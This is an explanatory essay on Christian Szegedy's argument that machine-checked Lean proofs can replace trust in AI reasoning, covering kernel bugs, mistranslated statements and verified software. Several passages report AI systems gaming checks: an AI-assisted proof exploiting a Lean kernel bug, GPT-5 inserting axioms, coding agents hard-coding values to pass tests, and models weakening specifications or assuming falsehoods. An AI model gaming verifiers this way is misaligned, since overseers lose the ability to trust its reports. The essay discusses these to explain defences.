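# Christian Szegedy's case for formal verification as the basis of trustworthy AI reasoning

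## What Szegedy argues, and why he thinks proofs can replace trust

Christian Szegedy, a mathematician and deep-learning researcher, wants AI systems to write their reasoning in a form that a computer can check step by step. His proposal relies on formal verification, which means using a computer to check a proof that a mathematical statement holds or that a program meets its specification (a formal statement of what the program must do). Mathematicians and chip designers used it long before the current wave of AI. Szegedy wants it to be the reason people accept an AI system's conclusions. They would then have to trust a small checking program, but would not need to know whether the AI is competent or honest.

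Szegedy came to the subject from image recognition. A profile on a podcast's website, TWIML AI's *Christian Szegedy*, lists a doctorate in mathematics, work on chip design, and his best-known results: the Inception network for computer vision, batch normalization (a way of rescaling the signals inside a neural network during training) and adversarial examples. Adversarial examples are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet a network misclassifies them. They bear on his current argument because they showed that a network can do well on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs designed to cause errors.

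From 2016 Szegedy worked at Google on neural networks that prove theorems. He later co-founded xAI with Elon Musk. Jesse Han, the chief executive of Morph Labs, announced him as the company's chief scientist in *The infrastructure for the singularity* (2025) and credited him with leading the work on code reasoning for xAI's Grok 3 model. By December 2025 he had founded a spin-out, Math Inc, according to the episode notes of The Flip Side's *Chris Szegedy on Co-Founding xAI with Elon Musk* (2025).

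Math Inc sells what Szegedy advocates. Its product, Gauss, is an AI agent for autoformalization, the automatic translation of mathematics written for people into statements and proofs that a computer can check. When Math, Inc. (2026) announced one of Gauss's results, it thanked a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA for support and invited readers to register for early access. Hack VC, one of its investors, summarises the company's thesis in *Why we invested in Math Inc* as "a proof is the product" wherever software must not fail. Szegedy had set out the core of the argument in 2019, while still at Google, so it did not originate with the companies. But their forecasts of how far the method will reach deserve the same skepticism as any vendor's.

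### How a proof assistant works

A formal proof, as Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it, is one whose every step somebody or something has checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A person could do this by hand in theory. In practice there are too many steps, and mathematicians use a proof assistant, software in which they write statements and proofs in a precise language. The most popular among them is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Two lines of Lean are enough to show the principle:

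```
example (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n     := rfl   -- accepted
example (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n + 1 := rfl   -- rejected
```

Each line concerns an arbitrary natural number n. The formal statement, the exact claim to be proved, comes just before `:=`, and the proof comes after it. Both proofs are the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which amounts to the claim that the two sides are identical once Lean unfolds the definitions. Lean's definition of addition turns n + 0 into n, so the first line passes. In the second line, the left side becomes n and the right side becomes the number after n. These differ, so Lean reports an error, and no other proof would work because the statement is false.

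The false equation compiles in Lean as a statement. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean for mathematicians, stresses that a false statement will compile and only a proof of it will fail to. People tend to call both the statement and the proof "the theorem", which is one way to misread the phrase "checked in Lean".

Serious proofs run to thousands of lines, and nobody writes out every elementary inference. Authors use tactics, which are programs that search for steps or rewrite expressions for them. A tactic may be long, badly written or, these days, a neural network. The kernel, the small, fixed part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects each proof, still checks whatever the tactic produces. Szegedy (2019) points out in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, the draft paper where he first set out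 his programme at length, that because the kernel is small and does not change, people can add arbitrarily complex subroutines to the system without endangering the correctness of its proofs. Finding a proof can take insight, luck or a lot of computing power, but checking it only requires going through its steps, and the result does not depend on who wrote the proof.

Proofs also build on one another. By Hales's count, Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code. The author of a new proof can use these definitions and cite these theorems without proving them again. In 2019 Szegedy noted that Lean still lacked a significant library, and he recommended older proof assistants (HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle) partly because they had large libraries. Mathlib's growth has since removed that objection, and Math Inc's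 agents now work with Lean.

The kernel is itself software, so it can have bugs, and a serious one came to light in July 2026. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the example that opens Szegedy's draft, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. According to the developers' account, excerpted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited an error in how the kernel handled one class of definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

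An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But according to the Lean release notes (2026), Kumar had shown that a single file could exploit the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda at once. A second checker therefore makes deception harder but does not rule it out. A more ambitious remedy is to verify the checker itself. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker for Lean written in Lean, along with proofs that parts of the kernel are correct, and that work had already uncovered an earlier bug of the same kind.

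These episodes are evidence against claims of absolute certainty, and an AI that developers reward for getting proofs past the kernel has a strong incentive to find more bugs. They do less damage to Szegedy's main point, which is that trust has moved from a huge neural network that nobody can read to a small program that outsiders can inspect, rewrite independently and repair.

### The argument

Put together from the 2019 draft and the accounts of his later interviews, Szegedy's case has five steps.

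1. AI reasoning in ordinary language can be wrong, and it can be subverted by people who want it to go wrong. This contrast between informal and provably correct reasoning appears in the published description of a September 2025 interview, TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025).

2. A proof that the kernel accepts is correct whoever wrote it. Users need not understand the author or even read the proof, a point that also appears in the company's vision statement, Math, Inc.'s *A new dawn*.

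3. All precise reasoning can take this form, including reasoning about programs and physical models.

4. People are far too slow to do the writing.

5. AI must therefore do it, by autoformalization.

The boldest of these is the claim that all precise reasoning can be formalized. Szegedy defends it almost by definition. He counts whatever we can specify precisely as mathematics, so working out whether a program is correct and deriving the consequences of a physical model are the same kind of activity. He requires that the reasoning start from fully formalized premises, which is a large condition. A kernel can establish that a conclusion follows from a model of a bridge or a cell, but not that the model is accurate.

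Szegedy explains why no single procedure can settle every mathematical question. Essentially every mathematical statement, he writes, translates into the question of whether some computer program eventually stops, and no program can answer that question in general (the halting problem). Specialised tools such as SAT solvers handle narrower problems. They decide whether an expression built from true-or-false variables can be true. They work remarkably well on chip designs, and one produced a 200-terabyte proof of a previously unsolved conjecture. But a SAT solver cannot prove even that a + b = b + a for all integers, because the claim covers infinitely many cases. Other automatic provers can handle infinity, but most rely on rules of thumb that engineers wrote by hand, and they do not improve with use. Szegedy concluded from these limits that a general reasoner would have to learn.

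The evidence that people formalize mathematics too slowly is hard to dispute. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, reports that the formal proof took about 20 years of human work and fills some 500,000 lines. Formalization also requires programming skills that few mathematicians want to learn. Szegedy wrote in 2019 that without automation, people were highly unlikely to formalize a significant portion of mathematics in the coming decades. The idea that AI could take over the job was still a forecast then, but in October 2026 Hales called autoformalization "a practical reality".

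### Why begin with human mathematics

Szegedy considered and rejected a simpler option, in which an AI would ignore human writing and prove theorems from the axioms, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered board games by playing against itself. Mathematics has no rule that determines which theorems are worth proving, whereas a game's rules determine who has won. In *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, the slides for a July 2020 talk, Szegedy (2020) calls this the "interestingness problem" and identifies it as the obstacle to self-play.

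In the 2019 draft, Szegedy adds practical reasons for building a system that reads human mathematics. A prover needs a wide range of formal statements for training and testing, but most mathematics exists only in natural language. A system that developed its own definitions would produce what Szegedy calls "alien mathematics", which people would struggle to decipher even if every line were correct. People would also have to formalize each new field of application by hand before the system could be useful there. Reading human mathematics addresses all three problems, though this is harder to engineer.

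Experiments at Google gave the idea some support. Szegedy's slides report results for DeepHOL, a neural prover tested on theorems from HOL Light's libraries. A version that imitated human proofs proved 50% of them. One that learned by trial and error, without human proofs, proved 56%, and combining the two methods raised this to 60%. A machine could evidently learn a good deal about proving from the proof checker's feedback alone. But people had chosen the theorems, so the experiments did not address how a system should choose what to prove on its own.

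Math Inc has since proposed an answer. *A new dawn* suggests measuring a new result's significance by how much it connects to and influences the rest of the formal library, and training agents to seek results that score well. The statement offers no evidence that such a score would match what mathematicians care about.

Szegedy expected translating and proving to improve each other. Mathematicians routinely skip steps on paper, and a stronger prover can fill larger gaps, which makes more of the literature translatable. Each successful translation gives the prover new material and evidence of which directions people have found worth exploring. He therefore thought one system that did both jobs would be easier to build than a system for either alone.

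The draft sketches a mechanism for this loop. One network reads the image of a page and predicts a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the formal statement the page should be translated into. A second network assigns vectors to actual formal statements, placing those with similar meanings close together. A third guides a search that derives new theorems from ones already proved, aiming for one whose vector is close to the prediction. If the search finds such a theorem and it is not trivially true, the page and the theorem become a training example for the translator. Searches that miss are also useful, because the designers can treat whatever theorem the search reached as if it had been the goal, and train on that.

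Szegedy preferred this indirect method to direct translation because it tolerates errors. A bad prediction misdirects the search, but only proved statements enter the collection. He also warned that the loop could build on its own mistranslations, which raises the question of what a checked proof means. His thesis has held up better than this 2019 plan for achieving it, as the field has since taken a more direct approach. Hales describes current autoformalization as an AI that reads a paper and outputs the formal proof.

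His later case puts more weight on training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and developers adjust it towards the attempts that earn a reward. For an essay or a piece of advice, the reward has to come from a person or another model, and both make mistakes that the model being trained can learn to exploit. For a proof of a fixed formal statement, the kernel supplies the reward by checking whether the proof is valid. *A new dawn* calls verified proofs "clear reward signals", and the description of the TWIML AI interview says that formal methods yield the verifiable data for training models to surpass human scientists in specialised domains. Apart from bugs in the checker, the reward reliably shows whether the proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether the statement was the right one to prove.

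### From general reasoning to trustworthy AI

Szegedy's argument originally centred on general reasoning rather than trust. In 2019 he wanted to build a machine that could reason about anything, and he predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade, most likely by way of a superhuman mathematician. The draft abstract of *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2020) mentions benefits for mathematical research, software and other AI systems that need a reasoning component, but not safety. The draft called autoformalization perhaps "the most promising path" to general-purpose reasoning, which the published version softened to "a promising path". In 2021 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk still introduced him as someone who saw mathematical ability as the litmus test for general reasoning, and autoformalization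 as a first step towards human-level AI.

Szegedy may have made safety part of his case before he joined xAI and Morph Labs. In the abstract of *AI for automating mathematics*, a talk for the Fields Institute in Toronto, he says that automating formalization could improve "the safety of AI systems". The abstract is undated, but the accompanying biography mentions neither company, which suggests that he wrote it before joining them.

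By 2025 the theme had a slogan, "verified superintelligence". When Han announced Szegedy's appointment, he used it to describe a model that would think for very long stretches, use formal verification software to examine and improve its own reasoning, and produce outputs that an algorithm could check. He tied the idea to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and to his product, saying that such a system could be built only on Morph's cloud. The description of the TWIML AI interview that September presents formal reasoning as a "robust path toward AI safety", and in December The Flip Side named reliability, safety and trust as the aims of Szegedy's work.

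The broadest version of Szegedy's argument dates from May 2026, in The Information Bottleneck's podcast interview *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026). According to the interview's published description, he left xAI to work on formal mathematics and regards Lean and autoformalization as the missing piece for trustworthy AI, "a machine-checkable layer underneath all reasoning". The description extends the promise to everyday software, chemistry and parts of biology, and mentions a bet with the AI researcher François Chollet that AI would reach the level of a superhuman mathematician by 2026.

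This version of the argument requires much more of formal proof than the 2019 one did. Proofs used to teach a machine to reason only have to be good training material, because the machine can then reason informally about everything else. To replace trust, proofs have to cover the conclusions themselves, in every field where people rely on them. The interview's published timeline lists better verification and a much larger repository of formal mathematics as still missing, and it includes expanding Mathlib by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

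## Does a checked proof prove what was meant?

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot compare that statement with the conjecture somebody wanted to prove. If the translation is wrong, the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. Whoever reads the two side by side must judge whether the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it matches the intended informal claim. In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the company noze points out that a mistake at this step triggers no warning. This is the most direct objection to Szegedy's argument, because it holds even if everything he says about the kernel is true.

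### True for the wrong reason

Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input. The natural numbers include no negatives, so Lean's subtraction returns 0 whenever the real answer would fall below zero, and 2 − 3 = 0. For the same reason 1/0 = 0. Division of natural numbers also drops the remainder, which makes 1/2 equal to 0. Experienced users know these conventions, and Mathlib's theorems add conditions where they matter (a/a = 1 holds only if a is not zero). A careless translator can forget them, and Lean accepts all three of these lines:

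```
example : (2 : Nat) - 3 = 0           := rfl
example : ∃ n : Nat, n - 5 = n - 6    := ⟨0, rfl⟩
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1  := by norm_num
```

The second line appears to claim that subtracting 5 or 6 from some number gives the same result. That is false in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean n = 0 works because both sides become 0. The third line comes from Jason Rute, in a forum thread opened by Poiroux (2025), *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*. Lean treats 1 and 2 as natural numbers unless told otherwise, so 1/2 becomes 0 and the proof establishes only that 0 is less than 1. Since one half really is less than 1, the lemma looks correct until somebody needs it for actual fractions.

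Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. A theorem of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever nothing satisfies A, so a translator who writes incompatible conditions into A can prove any B.

### Szegedy's four failure modes

Szegedy recognized early that a checked proof might not prove what was meant. His 2019 draft describes a deliberately simple design in which a translator proposes several formal versions of an informal statement and a prover tries to prove or refute each one. When a version is correct but not trivial, the system keeps it and trains the translator on it.

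Szegedy lists four ways the training loop between translator and prover could fail, including the following three. The initial translator may be too weak to start the loop. It may produce so many false statements that the prover can verify almost nothing and learning stalls. It may also master one area of mathematics and never manage the next.

The remaining failure, which matters most for trust, occurs when the test for keeping a translation is too lax. The system then trains on its own mistranslations, translates worse, and collects more of them. A prover filters out false statements, but `half_less_than_one` would pass. Only the requirement that a statement be "not trivially correct" could exclude it, and Szegedy admits that this notion is "a bit fuzzy". He also explains that translators go wrong easily because a paper may state an assumption many pages earlier, leave its definitions to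 a textbook, or use one word in slightly different senses.

Large language models gave the loop a usable starting point. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues, including Szegedy, used OpenAI's Codex to translate competition problems into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. They inspected 150 translations by hand and judged 38 (25.3%) perfect. The most common fault, in 46 cases, was a mismatch between an informal concept and its formal definition. In 26 cases an assumption was missing or inconsistent, an error that a proof assistant often won't catch.

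Training on machine-translated problems nevertheless raised their prover's success rate on a standard benchmark from 29.6% to 35.2%. Mistranslations evidently did not ruin the training, probably because a prover can still learn something about proving from a valid proof of the wrong theorem, though such a proof is no use to a person who wanted the right one.

### What people contributed to the later proofs

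The 2022 experiment translated short problems, but three years later Szegedy's colleagues at Morph Labs and Math Inc were formalizing whole theorems. The line counts below come from Math Inc's own announcement, *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*.

| Result | Date | Lines of Lean | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruijn's theorem on the abc conjecture | June 2025 | 3,500 | A list of intermediate statements |
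| Strong prime number theorem | September 2025 | 25,000 | A detailed written plan, revised when the AI got stuck |
| Sphere packing in dimension 8 | February 2026 | 70,000, including the human team's code | Two years of definitions, proofs and planning |
| Sphere packing in dimension 24 | February 2026 | About 130,000 more | The published paper |

The abc conjecture is roughly that when whole numbers a, b and c have no common factor and a + b = c, the product of the distinct primes dividing them is rarely much smaller than c. De Bruijn's theorem limits the number of exceptions among numbers up to N to a constant times N^(2/3). Trinity, an autoformalization system from Morph Labs, wrote the Lean proof of this theorem.

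In another forum thread, Srinivas's *Autoformalization of the probabilistic abc-conjecture* (2025), Bhavik Mehta describes how he checked the meaning of Trinity's theorem. He and a colleague had written their own definitions before the AI began work. He used Lean to prove that Trinity's definitions agreed with theirs, then derived his own version of the theorem from Trinity's. This is a stronger test than reading, but it only works if people have already written a version they trust.

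The prime number theorem describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, and the strong version gives a tighter bound on the error. Gauss wrote most of the proof of the strong version. Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc told the forum that his team had manually checked the critical statements. Gauss still mistranslated some lemmas, which it sometimes skipped and sometimes used in later steps. Poiroux said such lemmas are often impossible to prove, and a person then has to step in.

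Rute says the work took about three weeks, which fits the "just a few weeks" on Math, Inc.'s project page. The company's figure of two weeks is for sphere packing in dimension 24. Rute contrasts the three weeks with the 18 months or so that volunteers spent on an earlier prime number theorem project, but he notes that they were learning Lean as they went. Alex Kontorovich, who designed that project's plan, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that it relied on software engineers with a few spare hours at the weekend. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much faster Gauss is than experts.

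Sphere packing asks how densely equal spheres can fill a space. Math Inc says that Gauss proved "all remaining results" for dimension 8 in five days, and that the human team had expected to need six more months. According to the maintainers' history, Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, Maryna Viazovska, who discovered the original proof, had already written the first version of the plan, and her collaborators had spent two years building definitions and theory. When Gauss's code arrived, they checked that it had not changed their definitions and used only Lean's standard axioms.

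Poiroux told Scientific American, in *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, that for dimension 24 Math Inc gave Gauss only the paper, and Gauss wrote around 120,000 lines. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* gives a count of over 200,000 lines for dimension 24 alone, but Math Inc gives that figure as the total for both dimensions.

### What a reader of the Fermat proof must trust

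In August 2026 a team of AI agents running Anthropic's Claude model proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the run took about eleven days and produced 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was a one-line statement of the goal. Such a line could read:

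```
∀ n a b c : Nat, n > 2 → a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

A reader has to check that this line says what Fermat claimed, which takes a minute. The reader also has to trust the definitions it uses, which are only those of natural numbers, addition, powers and comparison. The line contains no subtraction or division, so the conventions that spoiled the earlier examples do not affect it.

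The proof also defines far harder objects, such as modular curves and Galois representations, but the reader can ignore these definitions because the meaning of the final line does not depend on them. If the agents had defined one of these objects wrongly, a later step might have failed, but if every step still passed, the final line would still be proved. When a theorem has an elementary statement, a reader checking that the formal statement matches the intended one therefore needs to read only one line of the 13 million.

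Many theorems are harder to state. The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with Claude in November 2026, is the claim that the interesting zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, all lie on one line. Stating it formally requires a correct definition of that function. Loeffler and Stoll had already published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could tailor it to the proof.

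*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers then read the definitions by hand. They also combined the proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the hypothesis. An error that made the formal statement too weak would probably have blocked that derivation, and Robin's inequality is much easier to read.

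Every proof also rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib uses three. One treats statements that imply each other as equal, another allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets authors treat equivalent objects as the same. Anyone can add another axiom in a single line, even one that assumes the theorem they want to prove.

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through its lemmas. It also reveals `sorry`, the placeholder that authors put where a proof is missing. In the thread on Gauss, Matthew Ballard recalls Szegedy remarking on a podcast that GPT-5 tended to insert axioms into Lean code. Anthropic set up its final build to fail unless the theorem depended on exactly Lean's three standard axioms.

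An AI could also change what the target statement means by redefining one of its terms elsewhere in the code. A tool called comparator guards against this. Someone writes the statement in a separate reference file that imports only Mathlib, and the tool checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement. It then rechecks the proof with the kernel.

The kernel is the last component that has to be trusted. Running several checkers written by different people is an obvious defence against kernel bugs, but the false Collatz proof of July 2026 got past both Lean's kernel and another checker, nanoda. According to the account on Tildes, only an out-of-date copy of nanoda accepted the proof, because nanoda had been fixed a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean. Kumar could not rule out that his AI model had read the report of the nanoda bug.

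Independent checkers protect better against accidents than against a prover that searches for bugs to exploit. The independent checker Nanoda accepted the Fermat proof, and the Riemann proof passed four checkers besides Lean's own. Two of those four come with a formal argument that they cannot accept a false proof. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, plans commands that would make such rechecking routine for every user.

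### Whether the formal proof should come first

Mathematicians have usually written a proof in prose, had colleagues check it, and formalized it much later, if at all. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Anthropic recounts that after two months of checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles a year and Richard Taylor's help to close. Wiles published the proof in 1995, 31 years before the Lean version.

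Gaps can also stay open much longer. Around 1983 mathematicians announced that they had completed the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, although one part of the proof, the quasithin case, was still missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in two volumes published in 2004.

The Riemann proof reached the public in the opposite order. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean on November 20, without a readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the next day, and attempts to explain it followed.

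Also on November 20, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil wrote that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. The episode is a strong argument for Szegedy's view that people should accept mathematics because a machine has checked it.

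The case for formal reasoning as the way to find proofs is weaker. Alpöge's note, as Maier summarises it, traces the argument to an older technique called Stepanov's method. It credits Claude with the decisive idea for adapting that method, and the idea was in ordinary mathematical language rather than formal language.

The excerpts that Anthropic published from the Fermat run are also mostly English mixed with formulas. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked in this informal style whether it was true. On the last day, one of these checkers passed a false lemma, and another agent caught the error by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Anthropic says that when Claude works on new results, it seems to test its hypotheses with partial Lean proofs, much as it does with numerical simulations. So formal proof can be the main grounds for believing a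 result even when much of the thinking is informal. Szegedy's argument about trust depends only on formal proof having that role, not on the thinking being formal.

Another risk is that a prose proof and a Lean proof released together may not match. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company had put its results into Lean. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The checked theorem can still be true, but the check does not assure readers that the written argument is correct. An AI that repairs a published proof while translating it, without reporting the change, would create the same mismatch.

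### Proofs that nobody understands

Many mathematicians want a proof to explain why something is true. According to Maier, nobody could explain the Riemann proof from end to end in the days after its release, and Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page working guide to the zeta-function case. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others, none of which it proves outright. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that Alpöge has since acknowledged that simplifying the argument is harder than he expected.

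None of this makes the theorem less certain. But one of Szegedy's reasons in 2019 for starting from human mathematics was to avoid "alien mathematics" that people could not decipher. The Riemann proof's statement is in human terms, but its argument comes close to the kind of mathematics he wanted to avoid.

Another complaint is that checked proofs can be hard to reuse. When Math Inc released its proof of the prime number theorem, Wrenna Robson wrote on the forum that the code's poor abstractions made it nearly useless in itself. Others doubted that such systems could manage a project that depended on many new definitions, as Fermat's Last Theorem does, but Claude's proof showed within a year that one could.

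It did not resolve the complaint about quality. Anthropic asked Claude to assess its own work, and the assessment was unflattering. The published code has no comments, and about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. An update to Lean and Mathlib forced changes in 26% of the proof files. The code would not be accepted into Mathlib in its current form.

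Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem at Imperial College London, is more optimistic. He told Anthropic that the proof shows AI-written formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon", because it consists of many layers. Its agents did build thousands of theorems on one another's work, but other people will find it harder to build on, because Claude proved several famous results, including Ribet's and Mazur's, only in the special cases that Fermat's theorem needed. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems, so anyone who wants to use one will have to read its formal statement and check what it says.

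## Can the method carry over from mathematics to software?

Szegedy thinks the gap between mathematics and software is small, because programs are already formal objects and he counts reasoning about them as mathematics. In his 2019 draft, he extended "formalization" to cover any process that turns an informal description into something a machine can execute, which makes programming one kind of formalization. He argued that a system trained on mathematics could then learn a programming language and the basics of a customer's field. It would then produce the formal specification, the code and the proof of correctness together from a plain-language description.

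Szegedy wanted to start with mathematics because he saw no way for a machine to learn programming from descriptions alone. A system that writes the wrong program for a description cannot detect the error, so it cannot learn from it. It would write the right program only if it could already translate descriptions into code. Developers would therefore have to supply many correct programs for it to learn from.

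As it turned out, people had already written those programs, and language models learned from them. Developers could then supply the missing signal by rewarding a model whenever its code passed tests. Szegedy was too pessimistic on this point, but tests are an unreliable reward. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) warn that rewarding passed tests can encourage an agent to exploit the testing set-up instead of writing the intended program. They propose replacing tests with checked proofs, much as Szegedy does.

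By May 2026, Szegedy was more concerned with the code that AI systems had learned to write. The Information Bottleneck describes him as wanting verified software in place of "vibe-coded" apps, which people make by telling an AI what they want and accepting the result. He complains that these apps break when somebody refactors them, or reorganises the code without intending to change what it does.

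### What a proof adds to testing

A test checks a program's output on one input, while a proof covers every input that the specification allows. Even a tiny function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) points out that many critical bugs occur in edge cases that nobody thought to test. One such bug, Shellshock, remained in the Unix shell Bash for 25 years.

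Even a complete set of input-output tests would miss some faults. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, gives an example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). An AI rewrites a library that encrypts web traffic, and the new version returns the right answer every time. But one branch depends on the secret key, so the running time varies slightly with the key, and an attacker who measures it can work out parts of the key. An attempt to prove that the running time does not depend on the key would fail at that branch.

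Programmers used to make up for the limits of testing by reading each other's code. De Moura argues that they can't keep doing this, and cites a 100,000-line compiler for the C language that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. (A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor.) The compiler can compile Linux, but he writes that it also hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. One case doesn't show how often coding agents cheat, and de Moura concedes that randomly generated tests would probably have caught this one. He worries more broadly that a capable enough system can fit itself to any fixed set of tests.

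He then writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", which is too strong. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write verified programs and had to block several tricks, such as bypassing the checker with a false assumption or replacing the specification with one that is always true. Developers can prevent both by freezing the specification and inspecting the axioms, but they cannot stop a model from exploiting a specification that is too weak.

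### What a sorting function has to do

Suppose somebody wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in order. This Lean program meets the specification:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function ignores its input and returns the empty list. The theorem is that no number in the output is larger than a number after it. This is true of an empty list because it contains no numbers, so the proof succeeds.

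The obvious fix is to add a second condition, `(sort xs).Perm xs`, which requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Returning the empty list is then wrong for every input except the empty list. Requiring only that the same numbers appear in both lists would let a program turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. A rearrangement keeps duplicates, so the only acceptable answer is [1, 3, 3]. With both conditions, each list of numbers has exactly one correct output.

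The specification still leaves out how long the function may take. A program could meet it by trying every ordering of the list until it found a sorted one. For 20 different numbers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and a computer checking a billion a second could need 77 years. *P³* (2026), a paper on planning code and proof together, notes that two common benchmarks set no limit on running time and that coding agents sometimes meet their specifications with impractical, exponential-time code.

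The specification also sets no limit on memory, and it allows the running time to reveal the numbers, which would matter if they were secret. If the function instead sorts customer records by age, the specification does not determine the order of two customers who are both 40.

An engineer can add all of these requirements, but has to think of them first. A proof about time or memory use needs a model of how the machine runs the program as well as a description of the output. De Moura accepts this and wants proof assistants to support specialised languages for reasoning about timing and memory layout.

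### How well AI writes verified code

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, uses the term "vericoding" for a division of labour in which a person writes the formal specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025), he reported success rates of 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The figures come from the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, of which he is a co-author, and they count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. Single models did worse:

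| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

One task is to write a function that adds two numbers represented as lists of binary digits. The specification requires the output to contain only zeros and ones and its value to equal the sum of the inputs. For most tasks, a model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. Most tasks required one function, and the solutions were typically under 100 lines.

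The languages differ partly because in Dafny and Verus an automatic solver does much of the proof, whereas in Lean the author has to guide the proof. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models were trained on far more mathematics than program verification in Lean. De Moura, who has a stake in the comparison, objects that proofs that depend on a solver's rules of thumb often break when the solver changes.

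Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and a further 15% were poor translations from another language. The proofs were valid, but roughly a quarter of them proved something other than what the original task required.

The success rates are badly out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks with GPT-5.4, which could search Mathlib and keep revising its work. It solved 95.0% of them within 50 calls to the model. This result isn't directly comparable with the 27% because Yao used a subset of the tasks and a larger budget. But tasks of this size no longer distinguish between strong systems, and Yao calls for harder ones drawn from modern code.

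Ganguly and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services (AWS), built EasyProver, a system that runs Anthropic's Fable 5 model as a team of agents. They first tested it on existing benchmarks. It settled all 189 tasks in VERINA and 597 of 600 in an industrial collection. The best result in the 2025 paper that introduced VERINA was 4.9%. These tasks supply both the program and the specification, so the system only has to produce a proof.

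"Settled" includes proving that the program does not meet its specification. The company Harmonic had earlier settled 183 of the 189 claims in the VERINA benchmark, proving 160 and showing that the other 23 were false as written.

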